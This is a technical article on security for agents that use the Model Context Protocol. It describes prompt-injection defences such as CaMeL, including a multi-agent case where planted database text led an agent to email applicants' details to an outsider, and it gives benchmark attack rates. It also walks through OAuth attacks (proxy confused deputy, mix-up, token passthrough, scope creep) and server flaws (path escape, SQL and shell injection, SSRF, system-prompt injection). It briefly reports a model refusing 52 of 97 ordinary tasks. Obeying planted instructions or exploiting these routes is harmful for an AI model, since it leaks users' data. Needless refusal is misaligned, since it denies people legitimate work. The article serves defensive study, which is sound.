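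A cruder use of labels keeps untrusted text away from the model altogether. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a system that ranks content by its author and by whether a maintainer has endorsed it. A workflow can accept only merged code, and a maintainer can admit a stranger's issue by adding a label or an emoji. The system tracks data from private repositories but does not yet stop it from leaking elsewhere.

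### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Labels on a whole context tend to become too strict. After the model has read one stranger's issue, everything it does in that conversation counts as untrusted, including things the developer asked for. Willison's Dual LLM pattern avoids this by having a privileged model plan the work without seeing untrusted text, while a quarantined model with no tools reads that text.

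CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns the pattern into a program. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. If the developer asks for a summary of issue 214 as a comment, the steps are:

1. The privileged model reads only the request and the tool descriptions. It writes a short Python program that fetches the issue, has the quarantined model summarise it and posts the result.
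2. A special interpreter runs the program and stores the issue's text in a variable, which the privileged model does not see.
3. The quarantined model reads the variable and returns a summary, which goes into a second variable.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks where the arguments came from and who may read them, and blocks any call that breaks a policy.

The stranger's instruction reaches only the quarantined model. It can spoil the summary, but it can't make the program read `deploy.env`, because no step in the program does that. It can also affect which of the existing steps run. For example, if the program closes an issue when the quarantined model judges it a duplicate, the stranger can try to influence that judgement.

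FIDES, another system from 2025, also keeps untrusted results in variables. In a version of this idea in Microsoft's Agent Framework, the planning model can open a variable when it needs to, but the model's context is then treated as untrusted. Designs also differ in their policies. *SPA* points out that detailed records of origin and permission can express rules that simple labels cannot, but that safety then depends on someone writing a correct policy for every tool.

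Protecting each agent separately is not enough when agents call one another, which happens in MCP whenever a server runs its own model. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, in which one read a database, one sent notifications and one coordinated the other two. An instruction planted in the database passed harmlessly through the first two programs as data. The coordinator then inserted the text into its request to the notification agent, whose planner treated it as the user's words and emailed the job applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data in separate fields, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

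### Attack rates and completed tasks

To measure the effect, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, which contains ordinary tasks and attacks, so that a coordinating agent had to delegate to specialised agents. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each configuration. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
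| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the strongest models in the test, resisted nearly every attack without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's attack success rate of zero does not show that it is immune, because the attacks were fixed in advance and an attacker who adapts to the model may do better. They cite a large study in which at least some adaptive attacks succeeded against every frontier model tested. A model can also have a low rate because it is less capable. Flash Lite completed only 27.8% of the ordinary tasks, so it may have been unable to carry out many of the attackers' tasks.

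Fable 5's rate is harder to interpret because the model refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks. It may have associated the setting with attacks, and if it treats real work differently, its rate there may be higher than 1.5%. The researchers also report that it completed 69.1% of ordinary tasks without CaMeL, but 52 refusals would leave at most 46.4%.

Both defenses made the agents complete fewer tasks on a second benchmark, AssetOpsBench, which has 112 multi-step professional tasks and no attacker. Using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by a further 0.85 points for those two models. One reason is that the planner has to write code for a tool's output before any output exists. The researchers had to add a full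 description of each tool's output format to get reasonable results at all.

They also ran CaMeL without any policies on what data may go where, so these figures don't count the calls that such policies would block. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that the loss from flow rules grows with the number of tool calls a task needs. Assigning sensitive tools to particular agents reduced this loss. Some jobs conflict with the design. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that agents may legitimately need to follow outside documentation, and a planner that never reads it cannot take new steps from it.

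### Whether training could be enough

Relying on the model is reasonable given these numbers. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks unaided, while GPT-4.1 failed to resist more than a third. This kind of training needs no labels or policies and works with every server. CaMeL could not have improved on GPT-5.5's measured rate, and using it would have noticeably reduced the number of tasks completed.

However, zero successes in 949 attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4%, the top of the researchers' 95% confidence interval. At that rate, an attacker who filed 100 issues would have a 33% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent. At Fable 5's rate of 1.5%, the chance would be 78%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures could do better.

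A single successful attack can also use the agent's full authority. Microsoft advises designers to assume that an attacker or a model's mistake can make the agent do anything it could do for its user. A model that follows the stranger's instruction only once in 100 attempts still publishes the password, using the developer's own token.

A model that resists injection can also leak data when there is no attacker. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to answer his unanswered emails. One message, from Priya, contains unpublished sales figures, and another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but not allowed to see them. A helpful model might tell him. If each message is labeled with its permitted readers, a reply that draws on both has the readers {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent cannot send it to Marco without asking. A model cannot learn that rule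 in training because it depends on who may see what in Alex's company.

It is therefore better to use flow checks on calls that publish, send or delete something, where one mistake can do serious harm, while relying on the model's own resistance for the rest. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends keeping least privilege and adding labels on top of it. If the file server had been unable to open `deploy.env`, the stranger's instruction could not have exposed the file, whatever the model did.

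## Access tokens, scopes and delegated consent

A narrower token would also limit what a misdirected model can leak. The developer wants the issue-tracker server to work on one project, but its token gives access to all the others too. Servers and clients can obtain narrower tokens through OAuth, the standard underlying MCP's authorisation rules.

### The parties in OAuth

OAuth lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. The program receives an access token, a string that it sends with each request. Anyone who obtains the token can usually use it too, so the limits attached to it matter.

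| OAuth term | In the developer's set-up |
|---|---|
| User | The developer |
| Client | The host's client for the issue-tracker server |
| Protected service | The issue-tracker server |
| Authorisation server | The service that signs the developer in, asks for consent and issues tokens |
| Scope | A named permission attached to the token, such as `issues:read` |
| Audience | The service for which the token was issued and which alone should accept it |

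The tracker is a separate service with its own authorisation server, and the issue-tracker server is the tracker's client. The set-up therefore uses two tokens. The host's client sends a client token to the issue-tracker server, which sends a tracker token to the tracker. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found that 81 of the 119 servers they tested connected to another service in this way.

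### Whether MCP requires OAuth

Authorisation is optional in the protocol's July 2026 revision, as it was in the revision of 25 November 2025. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) only recommends its rules for HTTP implementations that support authorisation. A remote server that lets anyone call its tools can therefore conform to the protocol.

Authorisation is optional in MCP, but anyone who implements it must use an authorisation server that follows OAuth 2.1. This requirement may be why some accounts mistakenly describe OAuth as compulsory. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026), for example, states that the June 2025 revision mandates OAuth 2.1 for all hosted remote servers.

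Local servers should not use this procedure. They take their credentials from the environment instead, often as a long-lived API key that the user created by hand. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes how such keys reach servers through command-line arguments or environment variables, often from a configuration file that the host manages. The security company saw this pattern in the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab.

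The developer sees no MCP consent page for such a key, and the key keeps whatever permissions it had when the developer created it. The formatter can also read any configuration file that holds other servers' keys. The security company Astrix released a tool that fetches a key from a vault when the server starts, which keeps the key out of the file. But this doesn't narrow the key's permissions, as Skverer (2025) acknowledges in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*.

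### How a client obtains a token

Suppose the developer connects to the issue-tracker server for the first time. Under the July 2026 revision, the client obtains its token as follows:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it with a 401 error, which gives the address of a metadata document and should name the scopes the client needs.
2. The client fetches the document, which lists one or more authorisation servers, and chooses one.
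3. The client fetches that authorisation server's own metadata and records its issuer, the web address that identifies it.
4. The client identifies itself with a client ID.
5. The client creates a random secret and computes a hash of it. It then opens the developer's browser at the authorisation server, sending the hash, the scopes it wants and the address of the issue-tracker server.
6. The developer signs in and approves the request. The authorisation server sends the browser to the client's callback address with a short-lived authorisation code.
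7. The client sends the code and the original secret to the authorisation server and receives an access token.
8. The client attaches the token to every request. The issue-tracker server checks that the token is valid, that it was issued for this server and that it carries the necessary scopes.

A malicious server can put arbitrary addresses in the metadata, and a client that does not check them may send requests to machines inside a private network.

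The secret in steps 5 and 7 is part of PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). Someone who intercepts the code in step 6 cannot exchange it for a token without the secret, which the client has not yet sent anywhere. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* tells clients to stop if the authorisation server's metadata does not list support for PKCE.

PKCE only works if the authorisation server enforces it. Zhou and colleagues found that 81 of their 119 servers let a client leave out the hash or send the secret in its place. An attacker who also gets hold of the code can then obtain the token. One authorisation server also accepted a callback address the attacker had substituted, so the attacker could take over an account with a single link once the victim had approved the request.

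Access tokens should expire quickly, to limit how long a stolen one can be used. The authorisation server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can use to get new access tokens without asking the developer again, so one approval can last much longer than any single access token.

### Tokens issued for another service

The client names the server it wants the token for in step 5 and must name it again in step 7. An authorisation server that supports this feature then writes the name into the token as the token's audience, and the receiving server must reject tokens issued for any other server. If the receiving server skips this check, an attacker who compromises one service can gain access to another.

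Suppose the developer's company uses one authorisation server for both the issue-tracker server and a calendar server:

1. The developer connects to the calendar server, and the client sends it a token issued for the calendar.
2. An intruder who controls the calendar server copies the token and sends it to the issue-tracker server.
3. The issue-tracker server confirms that the company's authorisation server signed the token and that it has not expired. It doesn't check the audience.
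4. The intruder can now use the issue-tracker server as the developer, up to whatever scopes the server finds in the token.

With an audience check, the server would have refused the token at step 3. Clients must name the intended server even if the authorisation server ignores this. If it does, the token may carry no audience, and the receiving server has to confirm in some other way that the token was meant for it.

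The second failure, token passthrough, occurs when the issue-tracker server forwards the client's token to the tracker instead of using its own tracker token. This works only if the tracker accepts the client's token. Anyone who steals that token from the client can then use the tracker directly, bypassing the issue-tracker server's rate limits, checks and restricted set of tools.

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance adds that token passthrough makes logs harder to interpret. The tracker's logs may attribute a request to an identity other than the server that forwarded it. The issue-tracker server may also be unable to tell its clients apart because it cannot read the token. The protocol forbids servers to accept or forward tokens issued for another service. A server that calls another service must obtain a separate token from that service's authorisation server.

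Audience checks effectively limit where some stolen tokens can be used. A malicious calendar server, for example, receives only tokens issued for itself, and an issue-tracker server that checks the audience will reject them.

Audience restrictions give much less protection when the stolen token is for a server that connects to other services. An attacker can present a developer's client token to the issue-tracker server it was issued for, and the server then uses its own tracker token to carry out the request. If the same server also connects to the developer's email and cloud storage, the client token may give access to all three. The remaining limits are the scopes on the client token, the tools the server offers and the permissions of the tokens it holds.

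### The proxy-server attack

An attacker can sometimes obtain a valid client token for such a server without stealing one, by using the attack on proxy servers mentioned at the start. This attack requires four conditions.

| Condition | What it gives the attacker |
|---|---|
| The proxy uses one fixed client ID at the tracker's authorisation server. | The tracker cannot tell the proxy's clients apart. |
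| The proxy lets new clients register themselves. | The attacker can register a client whose callback address is the attacker's own website. |
| The tracker's authorisation server stores a cookie in the browser after the user first approves the fixed ID. | It can skip its consent page the next time. |
| The proxy does not ask for the user's consent to each client before it contacts the tracker. | The user never sees a page about the attacker's client. |

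Suppose the issue-tracker server meets all of these conditions:

1. The developer connects an ordinary client and approves the issue-tracker server on the tracker's consent page. The tracker's authorisation server stores its cookie.
2. The attacker registers a client with the issue-tracker server and sends the developer a link that starts an authorisation request for it.
3. The developer opens the link. The issue-tracker server forwards the browser to the tracker's authorisation server under its usual client ID.
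4. The tracker's authorisation server finds the cookie, concludes that the developer has already approved this client ID and skips the consent page.
5. It returns a code to the issue-tracker server, which exchanges the code for a tracker token.
6. The issue-tracker server creates a code of its own for the attacker's client and sends the developer's browser to the attacker's website with it.
7. The attacker exchanges that code for a client token and can now use the tracker as the developer.

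This is another case of the confused deputy, because the developer's approval of the issue-tracker server now covers every client that registers with it. PKCE doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker's client began the request and has the secret. An audience check doesn't prevent it either, because the authorisation server issued the final token for the right server.

To stop this attack, the proxy must show its own consent page before step 3 and record approval separately for each user and client. The page must name the client, list the tracker permissions it will receive and show the callback address. The developer would then see an unfamiliar client and callback address. The proxy must also reject any request whose callback address differs from the registered one, even slightly.

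The proxy gives each login attempt a random value, called the state, and stores it in the user's browser. When the browser returns from the tracker, the proxy checks that the state returned with it matches the stored copy. The proxy must store the state only after the user has approved its consent page. If it does so when it first displays the page, an attacker can send the browser on to the tracker without the user's approval, and the check will still succeed.

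Zhou and colleagues did not test for the attack with the cookie, so its frequency is unknown. They did find seven servers vulnerable to a related attack because they wrote the client's callback address into the state without protecting it. In one of these, a database management tool, an attacker could take a genuine login link, replace the address inside the state and send the link to a victim. After the victim approved, the server read the altered address and sent the authorisation code there. The server should keep the address in its own records or, as with `requestState`, add an integrity check.

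### Scope requests that widen access

The client and server also negotiate which scopes the token will carry. Unlike a list of declared features, the result grants authority.

The server should name the scopes it needs when it first refuses a request, and the client should ask for those. If the server names none, the client should ask for every scope in `scopes_supported`, a list in the server's metadata. When a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the server returns a 403 error listing the missing scopes. The client should then ask for a new token with both the scopes it requested before and those in the error. This process is called step-up authorisation in the protocol.

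Suppose the issue-tracker server advertises four scopes, A = {`issues:read`, `comments:write`, `projects:export`, `members:admin`}. The developer performs three operations in turn and approves every request.

| Operation | Scope it needs | Token if the server names scopes | Token if the first refusal names none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read issue 214 | `issues:read` | {`issues:read`} | A |
| Post a comment | `comments:write` | {`issues:read`, `comments:write`} | A |
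| Export the project | `projects:export` | {`issues:read`, `comments:write`, `projects:export`} | A |

If T is the set of scopes requested so far and C is the set in the new error, the next request is for T ∪ C. A union removes nothing, so T never shrinks. When the developer goes back to reading issues, the token still permits exports. In the last column, the client requested permission to manage the project's members before it had read any issues, and none of the three operations needs that permission.

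In the attack through issue 214, if the token carries only `issues:read`, the stranger's instruction to post a comment causes a 403 error. The developer may then see a request for permission to write comments after asking only for a summary, which is a good chance to notice that something is wrong. Once the developer has posted an ordinary comment, the token includes `comments:write`, and the same attack no longer triggers a permission request.

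The specification words the union rule in two ways. The step-up instructions tell the client to build on the scopes it previously requested, while an earlier passage refers to the scopes "previously granted". Suppose the client asks for all of A but the developer grants only `issues:read`, which an authorisation server may allow. When the developer later posts a comment, a client that follows the step-up instructions asks for all four scopes again, including the three that the developer turned down. A client that follows the earlier passage asks for only two, which avoids repeatedly asking the developer for permissions they have refused.

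### Reasons for broad requests

The specification's case for the union is practical. A new token that covered only comments would not let the client read issues, so an assistant that alternated between the two might need a new token each time. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that an agent can work for a long time and need more privileges as new information arrives. The protocol's November 2025 revision recommended that servers repeat the relevant existing scopes in each error. The July 2026 revision leaves the client to combine old and new scopes, so servers don't have to remember which ones each client already has.

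These are good reasons to avoid losing permissions, but one token doesn't have to carry every permission. A client could keep a read-only token for most calls and use a broader one only when a call needs it. The specification recommends the union but also lets clients handle the error in other suitable ways. Keeping separate tokens makes the software more complicated, and the host has to choose the right one for each call.

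The fallback to requesting every advertised scope is harder to defend. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance argues that a general-purpose client knows too little about each service to choose scopes, and that the authorisation server and the user can settle them on the consent page. It claims that this reduces friction while following the principle of least privilege. But the same guidance warns that stolen tokens are too powerful when the server lists every scope and the client requests them all, as it would under the fallback. It also warns that users abandon consent pages that list too many permissions.

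The two positions are compatible only if `scopes_supported` is short. Under the specification, the list is meant to hold only the scopes needed for basic use, and the guidance lists publishing every possible scope as a mistake. However, clients fall back on the list only when a server's first refusal names no scopes, although the specification recommends naming them there. A developer who skipped that step may well have neglected the list too. When a server publishes no list, the client sends no scopes and leaves the choice to the authorisation server. Clients could do the same whenever the first refusal names no scopes, although the authorisation server's default might also be too broad.

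Servers have similar freedom in a 403 error. The guidance says they may add related scopes, or any others they expect the client to need soon, to reduce the number of consent pages. It also lists bundling unrelated privileges to avoid future prompts as a mistake, so the server's author has to decide which additions are acceptable. If the issue-tracker server adds `projects:export` to its request for `comments:write`, a developer who approves the request to post one comment also allows the assistant to export the project.

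Even the narrowest scope in this example, `issues:read`, is too broad because it doesn't name a project. The developer can't limit the assistant to one project unless the server offers a separate scope for each project or restricts project access in some other way. The client token's scopes also don't limit what the tracker token allows, so the issue-tracker server has to request limited permissions from the tracker as well.

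### Mix-up attacks and issuer checks

The July 2026 revision closed a gap that arises because one client deals with many authorisation servers. In a mix-up attack, the client sends a code from an honest authorisation server to a dishonest one:

1. The developer connects to a malicious remote server, which names an authorisation server that the attacker runs. The client opens it in the browser.
2. The attacker's authorisation server redirects the browser to the honest one used by the issue-tracker server. It passes along the hash of the client's PKCE secret.
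3. The developer sees a familiar page and approves. The honest authorisation server returns a code to the client.
4. The client believes that the code came from the attacker's authorisation server, and sends the code and the PKCE secret there.
5. The attacker uses both to obtain a token for the issue-tracker server.

PKCE fails here because the client itself hands over the secret. Naming the intended server doesn't help, since the attacker can change the name during the redirect.

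Under the new rule, an authorisation server should include its issuer in the response at step 3. The client compares it with the issuer it recorded before opening the browser, finds that they differ and discards the code. The client must make this comparison whenever an issuer is present. If the authorisation server's metadata indicates that its responses include an issuer and the response has none, the client must reject the response. If the metadata doesn't indicate this and the response has no issuer, the client proceeds.

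That last case leaves the attack open. The client checks the metadata of the authorisation server it is apparently using, which here is the attacker's, and the attacker will not advertise that it includes an issuer. The developer is therefore safe only if the honest authorisation server includes its issuer, which the revision recommends but does not require. The maintainers expect to require it in a later revision.

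A second change concerns client credentials, such as the secret a client receives when it registers. *Client Registration* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires the client to record which issuer supplied its credentials and to use them only with that issuer. Otherwise, a malicious server could change its metadata to point to an attacker's authorisation server and get the client to send its existing credentials there.

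### From registration to metadata documents

Dynamic client registration lets a client register with an authorisation server automatically. The client sends its name and callback address, and receives a client ID. This suits MCP because any host may connect to any server, but the authorisation server often cannot verify who is registering.

Zhou and colleagues found that 114 of the 119 servers they studied let an anonymous client register any callback address. An attacker could register an address at their own website, send a victim a link and receive the authorisation code once the victim approved the request. In 72 of the servers, the consent page did not show the callback address, which made the attack harder for the victim to notice.

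These rates describe only servers that offer dynamic registration to outsiders. The researchers began with 2,428 servers that used OAuth, kept the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration and could fully test 119 of them. They report 325 confirmed flaws in total, but their counts for the individual flaws add up to 335, and they don't explain the difference.

The July 2026 revision deprecates dynamic registration in favour of client ID metadata documents. The client's ID is now a web address, where its maker publishes a file with the client's name and permitted callback addresses. The authorisation server fetches the file, checks that the ID inside matches the address exactly and refuses any callback that the file does not list. An attacker would need to control a well-known client's website to add a callback to its file.

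The documents show less about programs that run on the user's own machine. These programs usually receive the code at `localhost`, an address that every computer uses for itself. A document can show that a known company made the client, but not which program is listening at `localhost`. A malicious local program can present the known client's ID, listen at that address and collect the code. Authorisation servers must display the host name of the callback address and should add a warning if the client uses only `localhost`. But an honest client would produce the same host name, so the display does little to help the developer tell the two apart.

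The new documents also do not stop the proxy-server attack. An attacker can publish a file on their own website, list a callback address in it and present the file's address as a client ID. A proxy that accepts any such ID and does not ask the developer to approve each client would still forward the developer's browser to the tracker, where the cookie would let the request skip the consent screen. An authorisation server can accept only clients from domains it trusts, but this also shuts out legitimate clients from unfamiliar domains.

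Adoption will take time. The underlying standard, *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), is still a draft, and its latest known version was published on 6 July. Clients may still fall back to dynamic registration when an authorisation server doesn't support these documents, and the maintainers have said only that a future revision will remove that option.

### Enterprise-managed authorisation

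Individual consent is also difficult for companies, because each employee has to approve each server and nobody applies a single policy across the company. On 18 June 2026, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced a stable extension to MCP that moves the approval decision to the company's identity provider, the service employees use to log in to their work applications.

Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes the exchange:

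1. The employee logs in to the host through the identity provider, and the client receives proof of the employee's identity.
2. The client asks the identity provider for permission to use a particular MCP server.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy, such as which groups may use the server. If the policy allows access, it issues a signed statement.
4. The client gives this statement to the MCP server's authorisation server, which checks it and issues an access token.

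The employee doesn't see a consent page for each server. The company can also prevent the common mistake of connecting a personal account to a work tool, because employees no longer choose the account.

Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension. Anthropic added it to Claude, Claude Code and Cowork, and Microsoft added it to Visual Studio Code. The announcement named seven companies whose servers supported it: Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase. Atlassian, however, described its support as a private beta. In Anthropic's version, either the customer's identity provider or Claude can issue the signed statement. If Claude issues it, the server relies on Anthropic's signature.

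The documentation states that a company's revocation of an employee's access takes effect immediately in every client. This is true of new permissions, but an access token the client already holds should keep working until it expires, unless the authorisation server cancels it sooner, because the client does not contact the identity provider for each tool call. Short-lived tokens keep this delay small.

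Central control also changes what users agree to. Administrators choose the servers, and the host can connect all of them when an employee first logs in. An employee with all seven servers from the announcement would have 7 × 6 = 42 directed flows between them, even if that day's work needed only one. The identity provider decides who may use a server and with which scopes. It doesn't detect that the model has just read a stranger's issue and is about to post a private file, so the company still needs to check individual calls.

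### How many servers use OAuth

The two largest surveys of MCP credentials measured different things.

| | Skverer, October 2025 | Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What they examined | README files from 5,205 open-source repositories | 7,973 live remote servers |
| OAuth | 8.5% | 30.45% |
| Static keys or tokens | 53% | 29.00% |
| No credentials | About 12% | 40.55% |
| Unclear | 26.4% | – |

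The difference in OAuth use is not evidence of growth, because Skverer's repositories include servers that run locally, for which the protocol advises against its OAuth procedure. He used a language model to read the README files and notes that it had difficulty classifying credentials. About 30% of the repositories turned out not to contain a real server. His figures are therefore better evidence that static keys were common in late 2025 than of their exact share. Of the servers that used API keys, 79% read them from environment variables.

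Zhou and colleagues contacted each server directly, which is more reliable. In a manual check of 100 servers, one was not an MCP server. But they found their servers through search engines for internet-connected devices, which can miss servers behind firewalls or content delivery networks. Of the servers that required credentials, 51% used OAuth and 49% used static keys.

The researchers inspected servers that required no login. Most were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data, but one was a company's internal customer database, which would have let anyone retrieve more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses. In a separate scan of internet-facing servers, *Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 380 of the 414 it audited lacked OAuth, though some of those used fixed tokens or API keys instead.

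The operator's choice of hosting may matter as much as the protocol's rules. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* found no open servers among those hosted by Smithery, because the platform places its own OAuth login in front of every server. Of the servers hosted elsewhere, 35% were open, though that percentage is rough because it represents only seven servers.

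## Flaws in server code and in how servers are launched

Logins and narrow tokens control who can call a server, but the server's own code has to keep each call within its limits. An attacker who exploits a bug in that code may not need a language model. PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* explains that an MCP server on the web is an API that accepts requests from any client able to send them, and that it can have the same bugs as any other API.

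### File paths that escape the permitted folder

Until July 2025, the path check in the MCP project's reference file server had two bugs, which Beber found for the security company Cymulate and describes in *EscapeRoute*. This check alone kept the server inside its folder, because roots are only advice.

One bug was that the server accepted any path that began with the same characters as the allowed folder's path. If the developer allowed `/home/dev/app`, the server also accepted `/home/dev/app-secrets/key.txt`, although `app-secrets` is a separate folder next to `app`. The model could therefore list, read and change the files in `app-secrets`.

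The other bug involved symbolic links, which are entries in a folder that point to a file somewhere else. The server checked where each link led, but mishandled the result:

1. The model asks for `/home/dev/app/link`, which points to the developer's private login key.
2. The server follows the link, finds that the key is outside the allowed folder and raises an error.
3. The code that catches the error was written for files that do not exist yet. It checks the folder that contains the link instead of the link's target.
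4. That folder is allowed, so the server approves the original path. When it opens the link, the operating system takes it to the key.

Someone first has to create the link. In Beber's demonstration, an attacker with an ordinary account on the same machine made a folder whose name passed the faulty comparison and placed a link to a protected system file inside. Claude, running for a more privileged user, then read the file through the server. Git repositories can also contain symbolic links, so a developer might bring one into the project by accepting a stranger's code.

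Beber then used the server to write a file that macOS reads at login, which made the Calculator program open the next time the user logged in. A tool meant for editing files in one folder could therefore run programs. Its access was still limited to what the user's account allowed, but an administrator's account would have exposed most of the machine. During the tests, Claude's output included a warning that it had entered a folder missing from the server's list of allowed directories and that this might be a vulnerability, but the warning came after it had gained access.

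Beber reported the bugs on 30 March 2025, and a corrected version followed on 1 July. *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the comparison bug at 7.3 out of 10. It also describes the project's servers as reference implementations, so other authors may have copied the faulty check.

A sound path check first resolves all links, then accepts the result only if it is the allowed folder itself or begins with that folder's path followed by a slash. If resolving the path fails for any reason other than a missing file, the server should refuse the request.

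### Text passed to a database or a shell

An injection bug occurs when a program inserts a caller's text into a command and passes the result to an interpreter. The interpreter cannot distinguish the caller's text from the programmer's, so it may run instructions in the caller's text.

*Exposed by Design* describes a flaw in `lectorium-corpus-mcp`, a server with a tool for searching a collection of documents. The server put the user's search text directly into a database query. The researcher sent a search that added an always-true condition to the query, and the reply was much larger than normal because the database returned extra rows. He did not read those rows, so the test does not show whether any were confidential. The maintainer has released a fix. The usual remedy is a parameterised query, which sends the user's text to the database separately from the command.

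Injection into a shell is more dangerous because a shell can start any program the user can. MCPowered's *MCP security best practices* describes a case in `mcp-remote`, a proxy that connects local clients to remote servers. During login, a malicious server could supply a crafted address for the authorisation page. The proxy passed this address to the operating system's shell, which could run part of it as a command. A remote server could therefore run commands on the user's machine, which it normally cannot access.

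The Model Context Protocol security guidance forbids clients from opening web addresses through a shell. It also requires them to reject addresses that contain a script instead of pointing to a web page. If a client runs such a script in its own window, the script may be able to steal the token for a local proxy that launches servers. It can then send the proxy any command, and the proxy will run it as a legitimate request.

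A similar bug can affect a server that runs its own language model. *Exposed by Design* found that a server called `frootai` inserted the caller's text directly into its model's system prompt, so text that imitated the start of a new set of instructions controlled the model's replies. The maintainer responded by neutralising the characters that separate parts of the prompt, which blocks the tested attack. However, a language model has no equivalent of a parameterised query, so differently worded instructions may still work.

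### Requests to internal addresses

Some tools fetch a web address that the caller supplies. In server-side request forgery, an attacker uses such a tool to make the server fetch an address that the attacker cannot reach directly.

Suppose the issue-tracker server has a tool that previews links. The server's operator also runs an administration page without a password, because outsiders can't connect to it. A stranger puts that page's address in an issue, and the model asks for a preview. The server fetches the page from inside the network and returns its contents. If the server runs on a cloud machine, the stranger could instead use the address of the metadata service, which is fixed and internal. That service can supply the machine's cloud credentials to programs running on the machine.

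Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that five organisations have fixed bugs of this kind: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, reported all five.

A bug in versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases has a severity rating of 8.0. The software did not check the IP address it was about to contact and did not restrict redirects. An attacker who controlled part of a request's path could send the request to an internal service. Google added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges and a guard against DNS rebinding.

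That guard is necessary because a domain's owner can change the network address behind the name. The domain can point to a harmless public machine when the server checks it, then to an internal one when the server connects. The server therefore has to connect to the same address it checked. It also has to check every redirect, because a harmless page can redirect it to an internal address.

JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched documentation. According to Mohiuddin, one accepted only domains on a list, while the other fetched any address. The server was less safe than the Amazon project JPMorgan had adapted it from, which never fetched addresses supplied by the caller.

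In May, Mohiuddin had argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would make the same mistake. The five cases fit this prediction, but he was looking for the bug and doesn't say how often he found it. Ordinary web applications have the bug too, so the cases don't show that MCP makes it more common. Google's advisory is public, but several details of the other cases rest on his own account. He also says that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, have unresolved findings.

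Clients have a related weakness. A malicious server can put internal addresses in its OAuth metadata, and the client requests them during login. The client also sends data to one of these addresses, which could change something on an internal service, and its error messages may reveal what it found.

The risk is greatest for a host that runs in a company's data centre, where a client may have access to many internal services. The guidance recommends that clients require encrypted connections, block private address ranges and apply the same checks to redirects. It advises against writing the address check by hand, because attackers can write the same network address in several unusual notations. Operators can also route outgoing requests through a proxy that refuses internal destinations. Authorisation servers need similar protection when they fetch client ID metadata documents, because an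 unknown client chooses the address.

### A scan of public servers

*Exposed by Design* also tried to measure how common these bugs are. A single researcher searched eleven sources for public MCP servers, including package registries, server directories and search engines for internet-connected devices. He repeated the search four times between 15 and 24 July 2026 and sent each candidate the opening handshake to confirm that it was an MCP server.

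His software then inspected the servers' descriptions and called their tools with test inputs. It looked for signs of a bug, such as an unusually long reply, a delay or an error message that revealed internal details. He reviewed the most convincing results by hand.

| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Distinct servers confirmed | 640 |
| Servers tested | 414 |
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 68 |
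| Reported vulnerabilities already public | 19 |
| Tested servers without OAuth | 380 (91.8%) |
| Tools that appeared to offer shell execution | 687 |

The 68 vulnerabilities are the strongest result because each passed a manual check, although outsiders cannot yet examine the 49 that remain confidential. The automatic counts are less certain because the researcher has not measured the software's error rate, and he or she asks readers to treat them as estimates. The software flagged 38 servers for command injection and 29 for request forgery. Its findings totaled 275, excluding authentication, compared with the 68 vulnerabilities of all kinds that passed review.

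The 91.8% figure is weak evidence about MCP servers in general. The paper states that the researcher tested only servers with no authentication requirement, which excludes most servers that use OAuth properly. Zhou and colleagues included servers that asked for credentials, and found OAuth on about 30% of those they measured. In the only run that counted servers whose tools anyone could call without a credential, there were 106 out of 464, or 23%. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that all 414 tested servers were open, so the true share is unclear.

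The count of 687 shell tools comes from names, descriptions and input schemas, so a tool called `run_command` could be counted even if it runs commands only in a disposable container or refuses them when called. The researcher sent only harmless test commands, and the paper doesn't report how many of the tools ran one. The paper gives its critical rating to servers with shell access and no login, and the three runs that recorded this rating found 17, 41 and 35 of them, so a fairly small group of servers probably offered most of the 687 tools. Even one working shell tool would give a stranger control of whatever its process can reach.

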